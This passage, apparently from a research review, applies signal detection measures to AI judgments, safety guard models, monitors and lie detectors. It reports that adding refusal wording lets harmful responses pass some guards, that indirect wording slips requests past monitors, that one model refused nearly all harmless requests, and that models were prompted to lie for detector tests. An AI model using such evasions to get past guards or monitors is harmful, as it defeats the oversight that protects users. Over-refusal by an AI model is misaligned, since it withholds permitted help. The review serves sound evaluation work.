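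Much of the effect of distillation was a stronger preference for the word "yes". On FLIPACT, the distilled Qwen3-8B acted 30 percentage points more often under the original wording but 11 points less often when "no" meant "act". The other three models also acted less often under the reversed wording. To find out whether anything more had changed, Dong and colleagues trained two of the models to imitate a copy with an artificial preference for "yes". On two benchmarks where "yes" is not an answer, the original distillation moved c further than this training did, but the shifts were small (0.04 to 0.07 on When2Call). The experiment clearly shows that a response bias can move while discrimination stays the same, but it is weaker evidence that the bias was a general readiness to act.

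Training on the correct answers changed both discrimination and the answering tendency. The slope a at least doubled in two models, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points in all four. Better discrimination explains part of the fall in τ. For Qwen3-8B, that improvement alone would have lowered τ from 2.33 to about 1, but τ fell to −0.02, so the criterion c must have moved too.

### When answers rank the cases the wrong way round

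Shifting a model's threshold cannot improve how it ranks the cases. The models in Laubrock's study ranked texts poorly even though the information they needed was available. Probes separated new human and AI texts with a median d' of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance and sometimes well below it. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B had a d' of −0.81 on the chat messages, and Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper passages.

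A negative d' here means that human texts tended to receive higher log-odds of "AI" than AI texts did. A biased threshold cannot explain this, because d' is calculated from each text's log-odds, not from the final answers. A general preference for "human" would lower every text's log-odds equally and leave the ranking intact. Unequal widths cannot explain it either, because the AUROC of two normal distributions falls below .5 only if the AI texts have the lower average.

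One likely cause is cues that work for some texts but mislead for others. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship. But in the chat messages, humans used long words and adjectives more often than the AI did. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper passages to the chats, they made the same kind of error, giving the AI messages lower scores than the human ones.

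A simple classifier based on word frequencies did about as well as the probes, so the cues were in the texts themselves. The probes' success therefore does not mean that the models recognised AI writing without reporting it. The comparison shows only that a model can answer poorly even when the relevant information is present.

Post-training made these judgments worse on average. Under identical prompts, d' fell in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version, and the average change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). But the effect depends on the prompt's wording, and only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease under all three versions.

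For another judgment, by contrast, post-training improved discrimination. The models read negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and said whether each was true. Probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, but the answers from the base version of Apertus, a Swiss open model, had a d' of −0.88, and those from the base version of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, had a d' of 0.80. Supervised fine-tuning raised d' to 4.54 for Apertus, the maximum the test could measure, and to 3.36 for OLMo 2.

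The base models may have judged whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the word "not". A probe trained on ordinary statements made that error in both models, ranking false negated statements above true ones. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into another to locate the change. Halfway through the network, copying the activations at the positions after the statement transferred all or nearly all of the repair. But in earlier layers of OLMo 2, copying the activations for the statement itself transferred up to 82% of it. Fine-tuning had therefore changed both how that model represented a negated sentence and how it turned that representation into an answer.

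### A constant answer with a good ranking

In 23 of 36 conditions, Laubrock's models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) showed in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that a constant answer can also hide good discrimination. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one small edit. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

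The model's internal preference for "yes" over "no" was still stronger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of .89. But the whole distribution of this preference lay about 4.6 standard deviations on the "yes" side of the threshold, so the model answered "yes" whether or not the conclusion was valid. The researchers fitted a single constant on other logical structures, and subtracting it from the preference raised accuracy to 81%. Placing four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 82% by moving the distribution to the threshold.

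If the two score distributions are normal with equal variance, an AUROC of .89 corresponds to a d' of 1.7, which limits accuracy on a balanced test to about 80%. The new threshold therefore recovered essentially all the accuracy available from the preference. A probe reached 90%, so closing the remaining gap requires something other than moving the threshold.

### Matching the repair to the fault

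Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the model's graded preference with a probe to find out which fault is present. The table extends their scheme to rankings below chance.

| Ranking by the model's preference | Ranking by a probe | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | the threshold is in the wrong place | move the threshold |
| near or below chance | good | the answer does not use the available information correctly | change how the model reads out its answer |
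| near chance | near chance | no usable distinction was found | train the distinction, or let the model work it out in steps |

Final answers alone cannot show which of these faults a model has. For example, the Llama model that refused 99% of both harmful and harmless disguised requests could have any of them.

Moving a threshold requires little data and no access to activations, but you need to know which way to move it. Steering every model towards acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 25 combinations that Dong and colleagues tested. When they used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength, only one combination got worse. Adding a constant, chosen in the same way, to the score of one answer word improved five of 20 combinations and made none worse.

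If a model's preference ranks the cases inversely on one kind of text, reversing its answers can make its judgments worse on another. Reversal would improve post-trained Gemma 3 12B's judgments of chat messages but worsen its judgments of textbook summaries, where its d' was +0.68. Labelled examples are safer because they show which cues matter for the texts at hand. With 16 of them in the prompt, d' rose reliably in eight of 11 tests on chat messages and four of six on textbook summaries, although some models remained below chance.

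Fine-tuning has a stronger effect, but the new readout may fail on other material. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2. The resulting model's d' was 4.28 on new articles of the same kind and 1.39 on textbook summaries, but −0.58 on chat messages. Models trained on random labels scored 0.13, 0.03 and −0.21 on the same three kinds of text. Probes still separated the chat messages about as well as before, so the training had taught the model to apply cues from news articles to chat messages, where those cues led to wrong answers.

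Engineers cannot assume that a direction that detects a property will also control it. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found that some directions in three models detected a concept, such as corrigibility, well but suppressed it when added to the activations. Identifying these directions and reversing their sign improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

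When neither the preference nor a probe separates the cases, a new threshold or readout has no ranking to recover. Villuri and colleagues found this in a task about an ant moving on a grid, where the preference had an AUROC of .54 and a probe .58 for long paths. Step-by-step reasoning may help in such cases. In Dong and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's slope from 0.04 to 0.42. In the larger Qwen3.5-27B, whose slope was already 0.57, reasoning left discrimination about the same and lowered τ from 2.67 to 1.57.

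Training models directly on the distinction can also improve discrimination, but the gain may be narrow. The models that Dong and colleagues trained on correct answers discriminated much better on new FLIPACT questions. On other benchmarks, d' rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers changed it by similar amounts.

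## Are harmful-content classifiers compared on discrimination or on their thresholds?

Thresholds are easiest to adjust in guard models, which normally base their verdicts on a score, but published comparisons of guards tend to leave the threshold at its default. A guard that separates harmful texts from harmless ones well can therefore rank low if its default threshold suits the test badly.

### From token probabilities to a label

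A guard is usually a language model that has to complete a text with a word such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, stop the text just before that word and record the model's raw scores for the two options. If these scores are s and u, the probability of "Unsafe" is:

p = eᵘ/(eᵘ + eˢ) = σ(u − s)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Dong and colleagues' fitted curves, and the difference u − s is the evidence. A threshold of 0.5 on p flags a message whenever u exceeds s, and a threshold of 0.1 also flags messages whose u is up to 2.2 below s.

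The default threshold of 0.5 does not guarantee a particular hit rate or false-alarm rate. A guard trained on data with few harmful messages, or with a narrow definition of harm, will tend to produce values of p that are too low on a test with many harmful messages or a broader definition.

### What F1 at 0.5 ranks

Many comparisons rank guards by F1 at this default threshold. On a balanced test, a guard with a d' of 2 and a c of +1 has an F1 of .66, while a guard with a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0 has an F1 of .77. The second guard ranks higher even though it discriminates less well.

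*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tested guards on 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. If a guard's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the guard can reach, or about 0.4 for a guard that can reach 0.8. A peak at 0.1 is well below that, so both guards probably underestimated the chance of harm in these texts.

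A third model, Gemma-3-it 27B, is a general chat model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard. It flagged too much, and changing the threshold made little difference, probably because its scores were so close to 0 or 1 that few of them lay between the thresholds tested. But it did not rank prompts worse than the other two models. Tasawong and colleagues report an average area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on prompts of 83.8 for Gemma, 80.2 for LlamaGuard and 78.3 for ShieldGemma. AUPRC covers all thresholds, although unlike AUROC it rises with the base rate.

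*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 guards on six datasets, and also finds that AUPRC and F1 rank them differently. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest average AUPRC, 94.1, but came fourth on F1 at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers' own LLaDA-Guard came fifth on AUPRC and first on F1. On one dataset, ShieldGemma 2B had a higher AUPRC than ShieldGemma 9B (90.9 against 88.4) but a much lower F1 (26.2 against 62.7).

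Lek and colleagues defend the fixed threshold by arguing that operators often don't know the base rate they would need to tune it. That is a good reason to report how a guard performs as delivered, but F1 still doesn't measure discrimination, and an operator with some labelled examples can adjust the threshold.

Comparisons are harder to interpret when only one classifier has a tuned threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard from the company Astroware, with thresholds calibrated on held-out data. On the ToxicChat benchmark, its 4-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 84.5, against 68.9 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Lek and colleagues obtained the same 68.9 for Qwen3Guard at the default threshold, along with an AUPRC of 89.8. A precision-recall curve with that area must reach an F1 of about 75 or more at some threshold. If the two reports used the same data, at least 6 of the 16 points between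 the guards come from Qwen3Guard's threshold.

F1 can rise while discrimination almost disappears. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026), a model called Laya classified social-media posts as offensive or inoffensive, with and without five similar labelled posts as examples. On one dataset, the examples raised F1 from 57.3 to 59.3 but lowered AUROC from .604 to .515, close to chance. They had mainly made Laya more likely to label posts offensive, and its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 43.3%. On another dataset, the examples raised AUROC from .658 to .723, but accuracy at the 0.5 threshold fell from 62.2% to 50.5%.

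A low miss rate can mislead in the same way. The smaller HaloGuard model missed 5.8% of harmful prompts in Indic languages, but it flagged 68.5% of harmless ones. In English it missed 0.3% and flagged 22.1%. The criterion c is about −1 in both, while d' is about 3.5 in English and 1.1 in the Indic languages. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms in the Indic languages, but it would also let through many more harmful prompts.

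### Guards that reason first

Some newer guards generate written reasoning before giving a verdict. That reasoning usually contains a conclusion already, so the guard assigns a probability near one to the verdict that matches it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were zero or one.

Scores like these leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. Suppose that 80% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones all score exactly 1. No threshold can separate messages with the same score, so the only way to reduce false alarms to 1% is to flag a random tenth of the messages that score 1. This also cuts the hit rate from 80% to 8%. Na found that the reasoning guard kept only about 10% of its recall when false alarms were limited to 1%.

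Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, gives a score without writing out reasoning. Its F1 was slightly higher than the reasoning guard's on harmful responses (77.3 against 76.6) and lower on harmful requests (75.9 against 78.7). Its scores are spread out enough that the threshold can be adjusted. At a threshold chosen for early interception, checking answers sentence by sentence, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. The two guards have different base models and training objectives, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

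Chegini and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by running the same models with it switched on and off. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier and tested it on nine benchmarks. Accuracy was 80.6% with reasoning, about 4 percentage points higher than without it. But when they raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, the hit rate was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

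At its default threshold, the reasoning version had a hit rate of 76.9% and a false-alarm rate of 15.3%, which gives a d' of about 1.8. If the scores for safe and unsafe messages were normally distributed with equal variance, that d' would give a hit rate of 29% at 1% false alarms, twice what the researchers measured. The calculation is rough because the rates are averages over nine benchmarks, but the shortfall fits the researchers' explanation that the model becomes more certain as it reasons, even when it is wrong. They stopped the reasoning after each word and asked for a verdict. In one example, the model's probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily towards certainty. The worst errors therefore get some of the highest scores, so a strict threshold cannot remove them.

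Reasoning usually raises accuracy at less strict thresholds, which is the argument for using it. The table gives average results on the same nine benchmarks for five models without safety fine-tuning, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy (%), off → on | AUROC, off → on | Hit rate (%) at 1% false alarms, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 54.5 → 65.8 | .801 → .733 | 21.7 → 3.5 |
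| Llama 8B | 80.0 → 77.7 | .882 → .852 | 31.8 → 29.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 78.6 → 78.9 | .876 → .855 | 33.5 → 21.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 79.4 → 81.9 | .885 → .886 | 32.6 → 30.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | .879 → .882 | 36.1 → 24.1 |

Accuracy rose in four of the five models, but AUROC rose in only two, and by no more than .003. For Llama 1B, accuracy improved by 11 points while AUROC fell by .068. Most of the gain in accuracy in these models seems to come from a better-placed threshold, which an operator could have set without the reasoning.

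Reasoning helps more on some tasks. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could spot answers that a source document did not support. On one set of medical questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 26.6% with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it made few false alarms even at the default threshold, which made the 1% limit easier to meet. Averaging the scores from both modes raised the figure to 79.2%, and on the other sets of questions the average generally matched or beat the better mode.

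Asking a model to state its confidence as a number does not solve the problem. Stated confidence ranked texts in nearly the same order as token probabilities did, but models used so few distinct numbers that, on several benchmarks, no threshold kept false alarms to 1% while catching any harmful text.

### Refusal wording taken as proof of harmlessness

A guard can also score well by relying on a cue that happens to match the correct label in both training and testing. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal wording is such a cue in the data used to train several guards. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these refusals are labeled "unharmful". In a second set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on such data can learn to treat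 refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless, although a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

To test for this, the researchers compared nine guards' verdicts on harmful responses with and without refusal wording, using neutral sentences as a control. The table gives the share of 282 harmful responses that a guard originally flagged but passed with at least one of three added sentences.

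| Guard | Training data | F1 on original responses | Passed with refusal wording | Passed with neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 75.9 | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 78.4 | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 79.3 | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 74.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | based on Aegis2 | 73.4 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

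WildGuard detected 67.4% of the original responses. Refusal wording cut that rate by more than half, while neutral sentences barely lowered it. Both kinds of sentence had about the same effect on the two guards trained on Aegis2 data, which includes more varied safe responses. But those two guards have the lowest F1 scores in the table, so choosing a guard by its score on the standard test would favour the ones that depend most on refusal wording.

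These results cover only harmful responses, so they do not show whether WildGuard still scores harmful responses higher than harmless ones when both contain refusal wording. If it does, refusal wording acts like a higher threshold for the texts that contain it; otherwise, the guard has lost discrimination on those texts. Determining which is true would require the scores of harmless responses with the same wording.

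The guards also differ in more than their training data. Still, the researchers lowered the average failure rate in seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining, by suppressing a small set of internal components. The guards recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before.

A guard can similarly rely on the user's prompt when it classifies a response. Tasawong and colleagues found that LlamaGuard-3 8B misclassified more than 99% of the pairs in which a safe prompt led to a harmful response, often labeling both safe. Benchmarks in which harmful responses nearly always follow harmful prompts would not reveal this failure.

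### Requests the model would refuse anyway

An ordinary benchmark counts every harmful request a guard catches, including those the chatbot behind it would have refused. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) counts catches separately for requests the chatbot refused and requests it answered. The test used 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks, each worded three ways that varied in how directly they stated the same aim. The protected model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, replied eight times to each version, and Karne counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied.

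Seven monitors then scored the requests. Four were guards that read text, and three read Gemma's internal activations. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. The table shows the results for the wording that Gemma answered most often, in 340 of the 647 cases. The d' values are calculated from the published recall and the 1% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | AUROC, all requests | Recall, refused | Recall, answered | d', refused | d', answered |
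|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | .70 | .26 | .04 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | .85 | .55 | .26 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| WildGuard | .96 | .63 | .47 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | .86 | .63 | .55 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Linear probe | .91 | .67 | .21 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention probe | .92 | .71 | .22 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Latent Guard | .83 | .66 | .24 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Within each row, both groups have the same threshold and harmless prompts, so the lower recall on answered requests reflects poorer discrimination, not a stricter threshold. Despite its high AUROC of .91, the linear probe caught only about a fifth of the requests that Gemma would have answered. Catching a request that Gemma would have refused can alert an operator to misuse, but it doesn't prevent a harmful answer.

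Answered requests might be less harmful, in which case the monitors would be right to pass them. Karne checked this with 344 requests that Gemma refused in their bluntest wording but answered in a milder one. Two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of them (86%). The other 47 are doubtful, but they are too few to explain the gap for most of the monitors.

The model and the monitors both appear to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard to correct this. Training on harmful requests in all three wordings raised recall on new answered requests from 24% to 98%, but the guard also flagged 16.1% of harmless requests in indirect wording, up from 0.6%. For indirect requests, these rates imply that d' rose from 1.8 to 3.0 while c fell from +1.6 to −0.5, so the guard became better at discriminating but also much readier to flag. Adding harmless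 requests in the same three wordings as a matched control lowered false alarms to 1.1% and recall to 89%, for a d' of 3.5. However, the retrained guard flagged 9.4% of XSTest's safe questions, which contain alarming words, compared with 0.4% before retraining.

The main comparison also held for a second protected model, Qwen3-32B. All the requests were single messages in English.

### When the benchmark may be wrong

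All these rates are calculated as if the benchmark's labels were correct, but when a guard's output differs from a label, either may be wrong. As with mislabelled controls in refusal tests, label errors usually lower the measured d', and they also shift c. For example, if a guard flags 95% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, but 7% of the messages labelled harmful are actually harmless, its measured c rises from 0 to +0.2, so it appears biased against flagging.

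Some texts have no clearly correct label. For part of SEA-SafeguardBench, four native annotators labelled each prompt and response as safe or unsafe. They disagreed more on cultural subjects than on general ones. For instance, some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not. Tasawong and colleagues labelled items without a clear majority "sensitive", then counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful.

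Counting sensitive prompts as safe lowers the share of harmful items, and AUPRC falls with that share even if a guard discriminates just as well. Average AUPRC was about 36 points lower on prompts asking for culturally harmful content than on general prompts, while the drop for responses was about 21 points. Part of the larger drop for prompts may come from the labelling rule. The researchers also report results without the sensitive items, which helps separate ambiguity from error.

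Developers sometimes attribute their guard's apparent mistakes to errors in the benchmark's labels. Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases in which HaloGuard disagreed with benchmark labels and judged 51.5% of them to be labelling errors. By its account, the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Some of its examples are persuasive, such as a request for a joke about men that the benchmark had labelled "harmful". Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. These rates imply that d' rose from 3.0 to 3.7 and c moved from +0.2 to 0.

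Astroware's correction method favours its own guard, although the company calls the corrected figures conservative. The reviewers applied the policy used to generate the guard's training data, so some of the label "errors" may be differences over what counts as harmful. They also reviewed only the prompts on which HaloGuard and the benchmark disagreed. If benchmarks often label harmless prompts as harmful, HaloGuard must have flagged some of those prompts too, and the benchmark counted these false alarms as hits. On a test with 1,000 prompts of each label and HaloGuard's original error rates, relabelling 77% of the misses as harmless gives a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. If 5% of the hits were also mislabelled harmless prompts, the true rate would be 7.9%.

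The company's figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. The false-alarm and miss rates are 4.7% and 7.7% in one table, but 3.5% and 9.6% in another. Both pairs imply a d' of about 3.1, so they look like one model at two thresholds. Yet the company concludes in one part of the report that the extra size mainly reduces misses, and in another that it mainly reduces false alarms. The smaller model's d' is 3.0, so on these averages the two models discriminate about equally well.

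A fairer review would randomly sample both cases where the guard and the benchmark agree and cases where they disagree, and give them to people who cannot see the guard's verdict. Checking the agreements matters most when the guard's training labels came from the same process as the benchmark's, because the guard may have learned the benchmark's mistakes. Each mistake it repeats counts as a correct answer and raises the measured d'.

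## When a system flags lies, does it recognise them or follow a habit?

Labels for lie detectors are even harder to check than labels for guard models. A reviewer can often tell from a message alone whether it is harmful. But this research commonly defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the label depends on both the facts and the speaker's beliefs. Researchers use language models to judge whether people are lying, and also build detectors for lies the models themselves tell.

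### Truth bias and lie bias

Truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. If "lie" is the "yes" answer, truth bias gives a positive c, and lie bias, the opposite tendency, gives a negative c. Deception researchers usually measure truth bias as the share of statements that a judge calls true, and they count anything above 50% as a bias. But this share also depends on the mix of statements. If 90% of the statements are true, a perfect judge with no bias would call 90% of them true.

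Accuracy depends on the mix too. If p is the share of lies, H the share of lies the judge catches and FA the share of truths it wrongly flags, then:

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − FA)

A judge with a strong truth bias has a low hit rate (H) and a low false-alarm rate (FA), so its accuracy rises as truths become more common, while the accuracy of a judge with a strong lie bias falls.

The first studies of language models found an extreme truth bias. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) reports that people judged 59% to 64% of statements true and were 50% to 53% accurate, while models from GPT-4's generation and earlier judged 67% to 99% true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reprints the models' combined rates for three prompts. With a neutral prompt, the models caught about 1% of lies and flagged 0.25% of truths. When the prompt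 raised the possibility of deception, they caught 4.5% and flagged 1.3%. When it gave the true proportion of lies, they caught 44.7% and flagged 22%. Across the three prompts, d' stays between 0.5 and 0.6, while c falls from +2.6 to +0.5. The models had seemed almost unable to detect lies mainly because they rarely answered "lie".

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies on an older model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When people described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements true and was 57.7% accurate. When people denied cheating under interrogation, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. On a set of interviews where human judges are right over 70% of the time, the model was right 15.9% of the time when the share of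 lies was realistic.

A lie bias can produce a collapse like this even if the judge doesn't change. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the 12 studies, the model judged 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths correctly. That gives a d' of only 0.2 and a c of −1.0. With equal numbers of truths and lies, accuracy is about 53%. If only 10% of the statements are lies, accuracy drops to 26%, and about nine in ten of the model's flags fall on honest people. The 15.9% must come from a different study in the series, because these rates cannot give an accuracy below 19.5% with any mix of truths and lies.

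### Do newer models judge people better?

Barkett and colleagues compared reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, with ordinary models from the same companies. Each model judged 100 truthful and 100 deceptive hotel reviews under each of three prompts. On average, the reasoning models called 59% of the reviews truthful and the ordinary models 71%. The table shows the results for the neutral prompt, with d' and c calculated from the published figures.

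| Model | Reasoning | Lies caught | Truths flagged | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | yes | 59% | 25% | 67.0% | 0.90 | +0.22 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | no | 10% | 1% | 54.5% | 1.04 | +1.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 53% | 14% | 69.5% | 1.16 | +0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | no | 33% | 8% | 62.5% | 0.97 | +0.92 |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 10% | 5% | 52.5% | 0.36 | +1.46 |
| DeepSeek V3 | no | 44% | 36% | 54.0% | 0.21 | +0.25 |

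The 12.5-point gap in accuracy between o3 and GPT-4.1 seems to come entirely from their thresholds, since both models average a d' of about 1.05 across the three prompts. However, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged only one truthful review, so its d' is imprecise. In the other two pairs, the reasoning model's average d' was higher by 0.2 to 0.4, but 200 reviews are too few to establish a difference of that size. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a much stronger truth bias than its ordinary one, so reasoning does not reliably reduce the bias.

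Barkett and colleagues interpret high accuracy on truths and low accuracy on lies as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. But a high threshold for calling something a lie is enough to produce this pattern, and the reviews were not the user's own claims.

Prompting a model to reason can reverse its bias. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) found that language models, including larger ones, called most texts truthful. Asking the models to reason step by step biased them towards calling texts lies. The researchers also collected arguments from people who had reported their own beliefs, and counted an argument as a lie if it went against the writer's belief, even if its facts were correct. Models that did well on older datasets performed near chance on these texts.

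That result casts doubt on how well the hotel reviews measure the ability to recognise lies. The truthful reviews came from genuine reviewers, while researchers commissioned the deceptive ones. A model could tell the two sources apart by style without recognising a lie, much as a classifier can separate badly matched refusal controls by vocabulary.

### Seven theories of lying

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, August 2026) tested whether theories of deception help models to spot lies. Four models judged 700 statements from five datasets, guided by each of seven theories in turn. The prompt always summarised the theory, and in half of the runs the model also received passages retrieved from the theory's main publications. The passages made no difference to accuracy (54.5% with them and 54.6% without) and lowered the share of statements judged true by less than three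 percentage points.

The choice of theory affected bias much more than accuracy. With truth-default theory, which holds that people are usually honest and usually believed, the models judged 88.1% of statements true. With the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check, they judged 32.2% true. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories changed response bias but hardly changed discrimination.

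The accuracy figures only weakly support this conclusion, because 59% of the judgments were of true statements. A program that called every statement true would have beaten the models' average accuracy with any of the seven theories. The models were more accurate with truth-default theory than with the verifiability approach (57.9% against 55.2%), but the combined rates for all five datasets give a d' of only 0.08 for truth-default theory and 0.51 for the verifiability approach. By this measure, the theories did affect discrimination.

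The separate results for each dataset support the researchers after all. The table gives values from the runs without retrieved passages for the two largest datasets, each of which has equal numbers of truths and lies.

| Theory in the prompt | Hotel reviews: accuracy | Hotel reviews: d' | Hotel reviews: c | Friends: d' | Friends: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | 71.9% | 1.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
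| Details and complications | 70.6% | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 63.0% | 1.2 | +1.1 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Four-factor theory | 60.5% | 0.9 | +1.0 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 57.4% | 1.3 | +1.7 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| Information manipulation theory | 56.4% | 1.2 | +1.7 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| Truth-default theory | 51.6% | 1.0 | +2.3 | 0.1 | +1.4 |

On the hotel reviews, accuracy varied by 20 points while d' stayed close to 1. On the statements about friends, d' was close to zero with every theory. Discrimination therefore depended mainly on the material, while the theory moved the threshold.

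Combining the datasets hid this because the models' thresholds also changed from one dataset to another. With Ekman's approach, which looks for emotions that escape the speaker's control, the models flagged 4% of truthful hotel reviews as lies, but 75% of truthful answers in one set of interviews about cheating. When the datasets are combined, these errors raise the overall false-alarm rate and lower d'. Accuracy can also vary widely without discrimination. In one set of the cheating interviews, where 84% of the answers were truthful, accuracy ranged from 32% to 74% although d' was near zero with every theory.

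Classifiers trained to detect lies do better than prompted chat models, but they seem to have stopped improving. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, October 2026) combined results for 3,653 text classifiers. Their average accuracy was 74.4% on an even mix of truths and lies, which corresponds to a d' of 1.3 if the threshold is at the midpoint. More complex models were only slightly more accurate.

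These classifiers also adapted poorly to uneven mixes. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, average accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% they would have scored by always choosing that class. With a d' of 1.3 and the best threshold for that mix, accuracy would be about 91%.

Many of the labels behind these results are doubtful. Only 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements whose truth researchers could fully verify. In about a quarter, researchers inferred the labels from sources such as court decisions or the impressions of human raters. Since people detect lies with close to chance accuracy and lean towards "true", labels based on their impressions probably contain the same truth bias.

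### Detectors for lies told by models

When the suspected liar is a language model, a detector can use evidence that is not available for people, such as the model's activations. Researchers train activation probes on the activations the model produces during honest and deceptive statements.

A log-probability classifier needs only the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. After the suspect statement, researchers ask the model a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions and record, for each one, how much more probable "yes" is than "no". The classifier then checks these numbers for patterns typical after a lie.

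The third kind of detector is another language model acting as a judge. It reads the conversation, including any reasoning the suspect model wrote before its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be a lie. All three kinds assess individual statements, whereas the reversed-question scores of Wu and colleagues describe a model's tendency over many questions.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. Two were activation probes. The "Apollo probe", based on work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, averages a score over every token of the model's answer. The "Did-You-Lie probe", which Cooney and colleagues developed, reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" after the model is asked whether it lied in its last message. The third was a classifier that used the model's log-probabilities on 50 unrelated questions.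 The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, which rated each transcript from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a lie. The researchers set thresholds for the other three so that each flagged 1% of ordinary answers to everyday instructions.

The first test used lies that a prompt had encouraged. The researchers chose trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty and one of 64 encouraging lying. The lying prompts included instructions, social pressure and role-play. Across 31 models with public weights, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the balanced accuracy of all four detectors rose with the capability of the model being tested (rank correlations between .41 and .71).

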